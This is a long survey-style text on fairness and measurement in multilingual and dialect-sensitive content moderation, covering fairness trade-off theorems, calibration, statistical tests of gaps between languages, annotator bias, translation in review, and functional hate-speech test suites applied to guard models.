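Suppose a classifier has 64% precision and a 20% miss rate in each of two languages. If 10% of posts are harmful in the first language, its false positive rate is 5%. If 20% are harmful in the second, its false positive rate is 11.25%, so its speakers lose harmless posts more than twice as often. The platform could instead hold the false positive rate at 5% and the miss rate at 20% in both languages, but precision would then be 64% in the first and 80% in the second. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that when prevalence differs, miss rates and precision can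 both be equal only if false positive rates are unequal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before a threshold is applied. They considered three conditions. Scores are calibrated in each group, the average score for harmful cases is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for harmless cases. Scores can meet all three conditions only if harmful content is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect.

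The reason is fairly simple. Let x be the average score of harmful posts and y the average score of harmless ones. Calibration makes the average over all posts equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in two languages but p differs, the equation can hold in both only if prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying all the conditions approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction, so allowing small deviations doesn't remove the conflict.

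Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rate in the data was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants.

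The theorems don't justify most bad moderation. In the earlier table of invented counts, the worse-served language had more wrongful flags, more misses and lower precision, and a better model could improve all three at once. Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the posts. If annotators mistake ordinary dialect for abuse, some of the measured difference in prevalence is labeling error.

### Levelling down, or a floor for everyone

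Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly because of the incentives it creates. A platform that can't moderate Swahili well would have to accept equally bad results in English, which would give it a reason to improve its Swahili model.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, object that equalising errors may only make things worse for the better-served group, without helping anybody else. They would instead choose the model h whose highest group error is as low as possible:

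minimise over h: max over groups k of error(k, h)

Under this rule, no group has a higher error than it would have if all groups had equal errors. However, the rule is useless when applied to only one kind of moderation error, because a system that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero in every language. Diana and colleagues therefore also propose a version that minimises overall error while keeping each group's false positive rate below a chosen limit. The minimum standard in the table adds a limit on misses.

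One very difficult language could determine the maximum error whatever developers do, leaving them no reason to improve the others. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) deals with this by minimising the second-highest error once the highest is as low as possible, then the next, and so on. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) apply a related idea from the philosopher John Rawls to choosing among pretrained models, by which a developer should consider a model's performance in its worst languages before its average.

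A minimum standard for both error rates seems the most sensible requirement for moderation, since making English moderation worse doesn't help speakers of other languages. But the standard can be set too low to be useful, and meeting it costs money. In *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) criticise platforms for spending where they have the most users. They propose allocating money by a risk function, R = f(vulnerability, service impact). Vulnerability covers conflict, instability and young users, and service impact covers how much a community relies on the platform and how badly the current models work. They don't specify f, so two platforms could use the formula and fund different languages.

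### Single-number measures

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Accuracy alone would be a poor indicator. Wei and colleagues built a ten-keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate on 1.7 million news comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

Mukherjee and Mathew propose the F1 parity ratio, which is F1 in a language divided by F1 in English. They call it crude and warn that the models, tasks and test data must be similar. The ratio also depends on the prevalence of harmful posts. Language A in the earlier table of counts had an F1 of 0.71, but with the same error rates it would have only 0.24 if 1% of posts were harmful. Two communities with identical error rates could therefore have a parity ratio of 0.33.

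Their equalised odds ratio avoids this problem. It compares recall in the two languages, dividing the lower figure by the higher, does the same for false positive rates, and reports the smaller result:

min( lower recall / higher recall, lower FPR / higher FPR )

A value of 1 means perfect equality. In the earlier table of counts, the recall ratio is 0.5 and the false positive ratio is 0.33, so the value is 0.33. But false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.3% also have a ratio of 0.33, even though almost nobody would wrongly lose a post in either language, so publishing the rates themselves is safer.

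Mukherjee and Mathew also suggest comparing how often appeals succeed in different languages. They acknowledge that this figure leaves out speakers who don't know they can appeal. It is also hard to interpret, because a high success rate may mean that reviewers are fair or that the original decisions were poor.

### Bad thresholds and bad models

In three new invented languages, A, B and C, the scores of harmless and harmful posts each follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the platform flags anything above 0.5. In A, harmless posts average 0.3, which is 1.25 standard deviations below the threshold, so the platform wrongly flags 10.6% of them. Harmful posts average 0.7, equally far above the threshold, so the platform misses 10.6% of them.

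| Language | Mean, harmless | Mean, harmful | Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0.96 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3.0% | 26.6% | 0.96 |
| B, new threshold | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0.96 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 37.7% | 37.7% | 0.67 |
| C, new threshold | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 10.6% | 73.4% | 0.67 |

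B's scores are all 0.1 too low. An audit that measured only wrongful removals would suggest that B's speakers get the best treatment, even though they see two and a half times as much of the abuse as speakers of A. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 corrects this miscalibration completely. C needs a better model, because its harmful and harmless posts get similar scores and changing the threshold can't separate them. Cutting C's false positives to A's level would mean missing almost three quarters of the abuse.

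Hardt and colleagues show how to set separate thresholds for each group. To do this for languages, a platform would need enough labelled local posts to find the right threshold for each language, and software that recognises which language a post is in.

There is evidence that toxicity scores shift with language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compared German tweets with their English translations on Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more tweets using the German scores than using the English ones. German has plenty of training text, so this fault is not confined to low-resource languages. However, the comparison can't show which scores were more accurate, and translation may have softened some insults.

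Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) measured calibration directly, though not in moderation, in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples from XNLI, the sentence-inference test. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.3 percentage points in English and 19.1 in Swahili. Languages with less pretraining text tended to have larger gaps.

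One remedy they tested is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Combined with label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly softened labels, it cut the average error outside English from 13.3 points to 4.9 without any local examples. Using local examples to choose T reduced it to 4.1. This takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it would not help language B, because dividing by T changes a model's confidence without changing which of two labels scores higher, so no post crosses a threshold of 0.5. It would matter to a platform that automatically deletes posts above a higher threshold, such as 0.95.

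A recent guard model makes the opposite errors from B. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller version of the model missed 9.5% of harm in English and less in every other language group, but wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. A version about five times larger narrowed the gap only slightly. The paper attributes this to the model's training data, which is plausible, but error rates at one threshold cannot show how much a higher threshold would help. Reporting AUC for each language group would show this.

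### Why some language always comes last

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers test it on 100 posts in each. By luck, it might make 6 errors in one language and 15 in another. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this test 20,000 times. On average, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points, though the system was equally good in all ten.

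Statistical theory gives the same answer. With 100 posts and a 10% error rate, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are about 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, and 3.08 × 3 is 9.2. Quadrupling the number of posts halves the standard error and therefore the gap. Testing more languages makes it larger, as the simulated averages show:

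| Posts per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same upward bias in all six measures of group differences it examined, including ratios and averages. If a company splits its test data once into 15 age groups and once into 40 languages, the model will tend to look more unfair by language even when the true differences between groups are equally large.

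Researchers usually estimate the gap's margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw new samples, with replacement, from their existing results, recalculate the gap for each sample, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps. This method fails here because the original results already contain chance differences between languages, and each redraw adds more. The redrawn gaps therefore tend to exceed the observed gap, which was already too large. The gap is also a maximum minus a minimum, so it can't be negative and the interval can't extend below zero. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, bootstrap intervals never included a true gap of zero, and they included a true gap of 10 points only 64–76% of the time instead of 95%.

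A permutation test works better. Researchers pool the results from every language and shuffle them, keeping the number of posts per language fixed, so that any remaining gap is due to chance. They repeat this thousands of times. The average shuffled gap is the gap to expect if every language were served equally, and the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

If many test sentences come from one template, they have to be shuffled as a group, because a system that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems and found that shuffling this way raised the expected gap for one kind of hate speech by a factor of about 1.7.

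Lum and colleagues offer an alternative that uses every language instead of only the best and worst. The variance of observed error rates equals the true variance, on average, plus the average squared standard error:

E[observed variance] = true variance + (1/K) × Σ σₖ²

Here K is the number of languages and σₖ the standard error in language k. Subtracting the last term removes the bias from a single estimate. For bootstrap intervals, their "double-corrected" version subtracts roughly twice as much, because resampling adds a second round of noise. Its 95% intervals contained the true variance in 93.0–99.7% of simulations, while uncorrected intervals did so in at most 15.4%.

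For each kind of error, Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the rate in every language, along with the number of cases and a 95% interval. They also recommend reporting the observed gap between languages and its p-value, the gap expected by chance, and the rate in the worst-served language. The worst-served language's rate is useful even when the gap isn't significant, because a system can be equally bad in every language.

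### How many posts are enough

If the error rate is 10% in most languages, researchers need about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These sample sizes barely change whether the comparison covers 5, 10 or 20 languages. Each type of error needs its own sample, so an audit that looks for 10-point differences in both types needs about 200 harmless posts and 200 harmful ones in every language.

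A large audit can still include too few harmless clips from one language group to measure its false positive rate precisely. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) tested a rebuilt version of a published TikTok classifier on 790 clips in Vietnamese, English or an unidentified language. The false positive rate was 8 percentage points higher for the unidentified group than for English, but that group contained only 12 harmless clips, two of which the system flagged. A 95% confidence interval for the group's false positive rate runs from about 5% to 45%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the test had only about 11% power, so the result is hardly evidence of equal treatment.

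They did find a significant difference earlier in the process, where they could use clips of every kind. The software passed the classifier at most 64 word pieces of text per clip, which cut off more of a Vietnamese clip than of an English one. An auditor with few labelled posts could start with checks like this.

Miss rates take more work to measure, because researchers have to look for harmful posts among everything the platform left up. If one remaining post in 1,000 is harmful, estimating that share to within 20% takes about 96,000 randomly chosen posts, by the standard formula. Wei and colleagues reduce the work by sorting posts into bands by classifier score and having people label a sample from each band. In their simulations, the best version cut labelling by up to half. A weak classifier doesn't bias the estimate, but it saves less labelling, so miss rates will probably take the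 most work to measure in the languages that models handle worst.

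## Experiments on human judges: dialect, translation and the labels models learn from

If the people labelling posts misread a dialect, a classifier trained on their labels learns the mistake, and an audit that relies on the same labels counts the mistake as a correct decision. The best evidence that this happens concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, although many don't use it and some other people do.

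English has more training text than any other language, so Sabadin and colleagues argue that a shortage of data can't fully explain why models misread one of its dialects. But Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite an estimate that the dialect itself makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters meant to remove toxic or low-quality text remove it too.

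### A dialect mistaken for abuse

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used software to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

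The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were biased. The smaller collection consisted of tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon, so its tweets in African American English may have been unusually rude.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (wording typical of white users). Its accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually gave them the same label. On 56 million other tweets, the average probability it assigned to "offensive" was 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The ratio between the two groups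 fell from about 2 to 1.5 when the researchers compared users who had reported their own race. Nobody had labelled these other tweets, so both ratios show bias only if harmful tweets are about equally common in the two groups.

Their annotation experiment is more informative because three separate groups of crowdworkers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group had no extra information, one saw each tweet's likely dialect, and the third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

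| What annotators considered | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When annotators knew a tweet's dialect, they gave roughly a fifth fewer "yes" answers to the question of whether it could offend someone. Knowing the dialect had no statistically significant effect on whether they found the tweet offensive themselves, but considering race did. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The results also combine harmless and abusive tweets, so annotators may have become more lenient about real abuse as well as correcting mistakes.

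Choosing annotators carefully doesn't seem to be enough. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods.

| Who labelled the dataset | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
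|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with outside reviewers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers told to consider context | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The gap usually shrank when Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word, but it didn't disappear. Despite the activists' politics, their labels produced a ratio of 2.0. But they labelled tweets that other researchers had found by searching for hateful terms, so some of the bias may come from the choice of tweets.

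### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings). For posts in African American English, the correlation between these scores and ratings of racism was only 0.09 (less than 1% of the variation), and the scores had no significant link to ratings of offensiveness.

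Sabadin and colleagues report these two findings side by side, but the first is far stronger. Going by this study, the main problem to expect from prejudiced annotators is missed abuse. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found somewhat clearer evidence of over-flagging. Conservatives in that study rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

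Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. The larger group of annotators included only about 80 Black participants, who rated five such posts, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, hiring annotators of a particular race may not fix a platform's labels.

### The dialect penalty in newer models

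The technology in the 2019 experiments is outdated, because the classifiers were small and learned almost everything from the labelled tweets. Some classifiers of a later type are also old now but still widely used. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one of them, toxic-bert, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English on average.

Newer systems show a more mixed pattern. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five English dialects. NSFW-T, an open-source text filter from 2022, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed most harmful prompts, catching 30.0% in standard English and 26.9% in African American English.

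Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to any unusual spelling. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos did not reproduce the effect of dialect. Retraining the NSFW-T type of filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed most of the bias, which suggests that the bias comes from the training data. The study used image prompts, which are rather different from social media posts, and dialect speakers did not write them.

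Chatbots can also treat the dialect more leniently. Haq and Saldías found that two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, almost never refused a request that opened with an instruction in African American English. But their study used one fixed instruction per dialect, and a chatbot's refusal is not a moderation decision. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in safety training were on average 4% less accurate on African American English than on mainstream English.

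Slurs that a community has reclaimed, and uses with pride or affection, are a harder test. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared eight language models with the majority view of community members on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

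A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, nearly every model scored below zero. WildGuard, a model built to screen chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. The F1 of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for reclaimed uses when its policy permitted them, but mostly because the model became more lenient. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

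*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Davidson gave models simulated posts that varied the slur and the author's identity, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. Larger models came close to human judgements, although biases remained, especially in smaller ones. The preprint, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that GPT-4o's decisions reflected norms about who may use reclaimed slurs. GPT-4o did much worse in Chance and Chang's test, possibly because it was given only the text. That explanation would fit the 2019 finding that human annotators judge differently when they know who is probably speaking.

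The dialect penalty persists in language models from 2025 and 2026, but its size and even its direction depend on the system. Swearing may still be part of the cause, since Ye, Song and colleagues found that several language models rely on it too heavily as a sign of hate. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Judging Mandarin posts through translation

Reviewers who can't read a language may have to judge a machine translation. Lien and Vishwanath (2025), in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, describe a leaked document showing that Facebook translated borderline posts into English with Google Translate for its reviewers. They took four Mandarin posts from the document, along with Facebook's translations, and asked people whether each post broke rules against hate speech, violent content, nudity or sexual solicitation.

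Mandarin speakers in Taiwan read the originals, and people in the United States read the translations. Both groups also judged five neutral statements, such as "Happy Birthday, son!", which served as attention checks. Lien and Vishwanath dropped anyone who objected to two or more of these, which left 88 of 100 Mandarin respondents and 175 of 274 English respondents.

| Mandarin post | Facebook's translation | Meaning given by Lien and Vishwanath | Who objected more |
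|---|---|---|---|
| 猴里屎也 | "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin readers |
| 賊婆 | "thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin readers |
| 陣頭、衣服脫掉就是流氓! | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | Zhentou (folk parade troupes) are hooligans when they undress | Mandarin readers, but not significantly |
| 死忠粉絲阿 | "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English readers |

Across all four posts, Mandarin readers objected more often (z = −4.42, p < .001). With samples of this size, that z-score implies a difference of at most about 14 percentage points in the share of objections. The test treats each person's four answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

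The two groups differed in country and culture as well as in the text they read. A third group reading Lien and Vishwanath's own English translations, which respondents weren't shown, would have helped to separate the effects of bad translation from those of cultural differences. Four posts are too few to show how often translation misleads reviewers. The study also provides little evidence about wrongful removal of ordinary posts, because the researchers used the neutral statements to exclude people.

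But even a well-trained reviewer could not recognise a death wish in the word "Monkey". If the platform then used the reviewer's decision as training data, its model would learn that the Mandarin original was harmless. Current language models probably translate slang better than the tool Facebook used, but a reviewer who can't read the original can't tell when a translation is wrong. Lien and Vishwanath propose asking randomly selected users who understand the language and using their answers in the final decision.

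### When native speakers disagree

Native speakers can disagree about how to label a post. 死忠粉絲 ordinarily means "die-hard fans", but Lien and Vishwanath interpret the post as an insult involving somebody called Chung. Without the surrounding conversation, two Mandarin speakers could reasonably label it differently. People interviewed for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which produced the slur labels that Chance and Chang used, also held different views of reclaimed language, even within the same community. Having native speakers label African-language posts avoids the translation problem, but the labelers may still disagree.

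The usual solution is a majority vote, which takes little effort and gives a classifier one label per post. But it treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous decision, and annotators who misread a post can outvote the only ones who understand it. If one in five annotators knows that a word is harmless in a certain dialect, and the rest take it for an insult, a random panel of five will get the label right only about 6% of the time, and a larger panel from the same pool would be right even less often.

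Under strict written guidelines, annotators judge whether a post breaks a rule rather than whether it offends them. This suits platforms, which need to apply the same rules to everybody and explain their decisions. Written rules can also settle some disputes that a vote cannot, such as whether a slur is harmful in a sentence praising the group. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs in such sentences as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. However, Sap and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had found bias against African American English in datasets whose annotators followed detailed definitions. Annotators who agree on a rule against insults can still disagree about what counts as an insult.

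Researchers can also keep every annotator's answer. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, treat disagreement as a sign that a post is socially ambiguous, and measure it by entropy:

H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the share of annotators who gave post x the label y. With two labels and base-2 logarithms, a unanimous panel has an entropy of 0 and a 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. A platform could send high-entropy posts to human reviewers. It would still have to decide whether to delete them, and someone would have to pay for several labels per post. Asking a language model to imitate annotators from different groups would be cheaper, but Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that giving models demographic personas lowered their confidence without bringing them closer to human judgements.

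A sensible approach would be to use written rules for the decision and keep each annotator's label to find where the rules or the annotators are failing. Majority votes seem adequate for posts that nearly everyone agrees on.

### Local prejudice

One objection to relying on community labels is that communities have prejudices too. If many Kenyan annotators disapprove of homosexuality, they might label a harmless post by a gay man as offensive and a threat against him as acceptable. The strong correlation between racist beliefs and tolerance of anti-Black posts gives some reason to worry, although the data come from Americans.

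Outsiders aren't neutral either. American crowdworkers brought their own assumptions to African American English. Replacing local prejudice with foreign prejudice is hardly an improvement, though recognizing this doesn't help the gay man in Kenya.

Another approach is to recruit annotators from groups targeted by abuse, and to publish information about annotators' backgrounds and attitudes along with the labels, as Sap and colleagues recommended in 2021. Researchers can then check whether, for example, Tamil speakers of different castes label the same posts differently. Recruiting this way may be dangerous where belonging to the group is illegal, and members of the group will sometimes disagree with each other.

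The most convincing reply is to split the judgment in two. Local speakers would say what a post means, who it is aimed at and how its target would probably take it, and a written policy would then determine whether it is allowed. A Kenyan annotator could report that "shoga" in a post refers to a gay man, without deciding whether posts may mention gay men. The separation is imperfect, since a prejudiced annotator may describe a threat as a joke. But it limits how much the annotator's own morals can affect the label, and it makes such misreadings easier to catch, because a second speaker can check a claim about meaning.

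## Controlled tests: the same kinds of sentence in many languages

Native speakers often disagree about whether real posts are hateful. Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by writing test sentences that are clearly hateful or clearly harmless. If they write the same kinds of sentence in several languages, they can also compare how well a system handles each language.

### How functional tests work

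Functional testing comes from software engineering, where testers check each of a program's functions separately. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied it to English hate speech in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and asked what moderation systems get wrong. They drew up 59 candidate tests from the answers and earlier research, and kept 29 for which they could write short, unambiguous sentences. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

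Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats or insults with misspelled words. The other eleven contain contrast cases, which are harmless sentences worded like hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is the contrast case for "I hate immigrants". A system that treats any mention of immigrants as a warning sign will flag both. Most of the sentences come from templates that the researchers filled with the names of seven groups, so that each group appears equally often. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them.

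The four systems tested did badly on many of the contrast cases. Google's Perspective was right about only 15.6% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it. All four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but none was right about more than 39.5% of reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja, a commercial system, was right about 96.2% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, but only because it flagged so little. It caught just 7.9% of the plainest expressions of hatred.

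*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. One native-speaking expert per language wrote the cases, 36,582 in all. They started from the English sentences but could adapt them freely. The Hindi cases, for instance, include hate against lower castes and people from North-East India. The Hindi is written in Latin script, and the Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic.

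Three crowdworkers checked the label on each sentence. The majority disagreed with the expert on 0.7% of the Italian cases but 21% of the French ones. The experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators ignoring the guidelines, so the team kept every case. That explanation may be right, but the disagreement makes the French results harder to interpret.

The choice of tests is still rather centered on English. The team dropped tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that double as slurs, because the English examples had no direct equivalents in most of the ten languages. So the suite can't measure mistakes like the one over the Basque insult *uso*.

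Röttger and colleagues used the suite to test a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on tweets, which they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Macro F1 was 71.5 in Mandarin but only 59.4 in Arabic and 58.1 in Hindi. Most of the difference came from over-flagging. The model correctly classified 81.4% of positive statements about protected groups in Italian but 40.0% in Hindi. In Spanish, it scored 84.7 on held-out posts from its own dataset but 69.5 on the suite, so good results on an ordinary test set did not reveal these weaknesses.

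*HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate Hindi suite, added six tests for text that involves more than one language. Every model it evaluated did very poorly on those tests.

### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used the English and multilingual suites to compare five openly available systems. They wanted to know whether a system classifies a sentence by what it does or merely by the words it contains. They therefore took their hateful cases, 138–145 per language, only from the test for implicit hate, which has no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. In a typical example, somebody says they would rather die than date a member of some group. The 882–973 harmless cases per language included condemnations of hate, negated hate, harmless swearing and ordinary mentions of protected groups.

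This is a deliberately hard test, since the harmless sentences often contain uglier words than the hateful ones. If PolyGuard flags 60% of these harmless sentences, it wouldn't necessarily flag 60% of ordinary harmless posts.

| System | What it is | Languages it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| HurtLex | Keyword list | More than 50 |
| Toxicity classifier | XLM-R fine-tuned to detect toxic text | 14, including 8 of the 11 tested |
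| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters | 119 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Larger model from the same family | 119 |
| PolyGuard | Guard model with 7 billion parameters | 17, including all 11 tested |

Mustafa and Wu report that PolyGuard's developers trained it on 1.91 million examples, 77% of which were machine translations from English-annotated sources. The developers took its harm categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and did not check whether the categories suited each of the 17 cultures.

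The guard models normally judge what people ask a chatbot, so Sabadin and colleagues presented each sentence as a user's message to a chatbot. PolyGuard returns a probability of harm, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a flag. Qwen3Guard can label a text "unsafe" or "controversial". They counted only "unsafe" as a flag, because counting both would have flagged 78–85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages. To save computing time, they ran the guard models on all the hateful cases but, in most languages, on only a random sample of about 418 harmless ones.

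For a human standard, they went back to the annotators who had checked the suites and calculated how well a typical individual did:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of hateful sentences flagged + share of harmless sentences left alone)

For an annotator who gives only yes-or-no answers, this equals AUC, so annotators can be compared with systems. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because AUC uses every score they give, while an annotator makes a single decision. The researchers counted a system as falling reliably short if the 95% interval for its shortfall was entirely above zero.

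The table gives AUC for every system except the keyword list, which produces no scores and so gets balanced accuracy.

| Language | Annotators | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classifier | HurtLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
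| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

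In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the annotators, by between 6 and 55 points. Three of the exceptions are the guard models in French, and these results reflect the French test more than the models, because French annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth, PolyGuard in Dutch, is only narrowly an exception. The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck excludes disputed sentences, but without English the systems still fell reliably short in 46 of 50 combinations.

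Some of the shortfall may come from the annotators following written guidelines about hate speech while the guard models applied their own, broader safety policies. A guard model may have reason to flag a request that quotes something vile, even if the user is condemning it. This difference in rules could explain some of the over-flagging, but not why the same model does so much worse in Arabic than in Spanish.

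### What larger models improved

The keyword list and the classifier scored close to chance in every language. The guard models did better, and the 8B version of Qwen3Guard did much better than the small one in nine of the eleven languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. PolyGuard also averaged 0.81 in those nine. In Arabic the two Qwen3Guard models scored 0.55 and 0.59, and in romanised Hindi both scored 0.54.

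Sabadin and colleagues conclude that greater capability widens the gap between languages, which is true of the full set but not of the other nine. Among those nine, the highest and lowest AUC were 0.14 apart for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.07 apart for the large one. If limited capacity causes part of the inequality, we would expect the gap to narrow in this way among languages the model has learned reasonably well. Extra parameters seem to help much less with a variety that the model has hardly learned.

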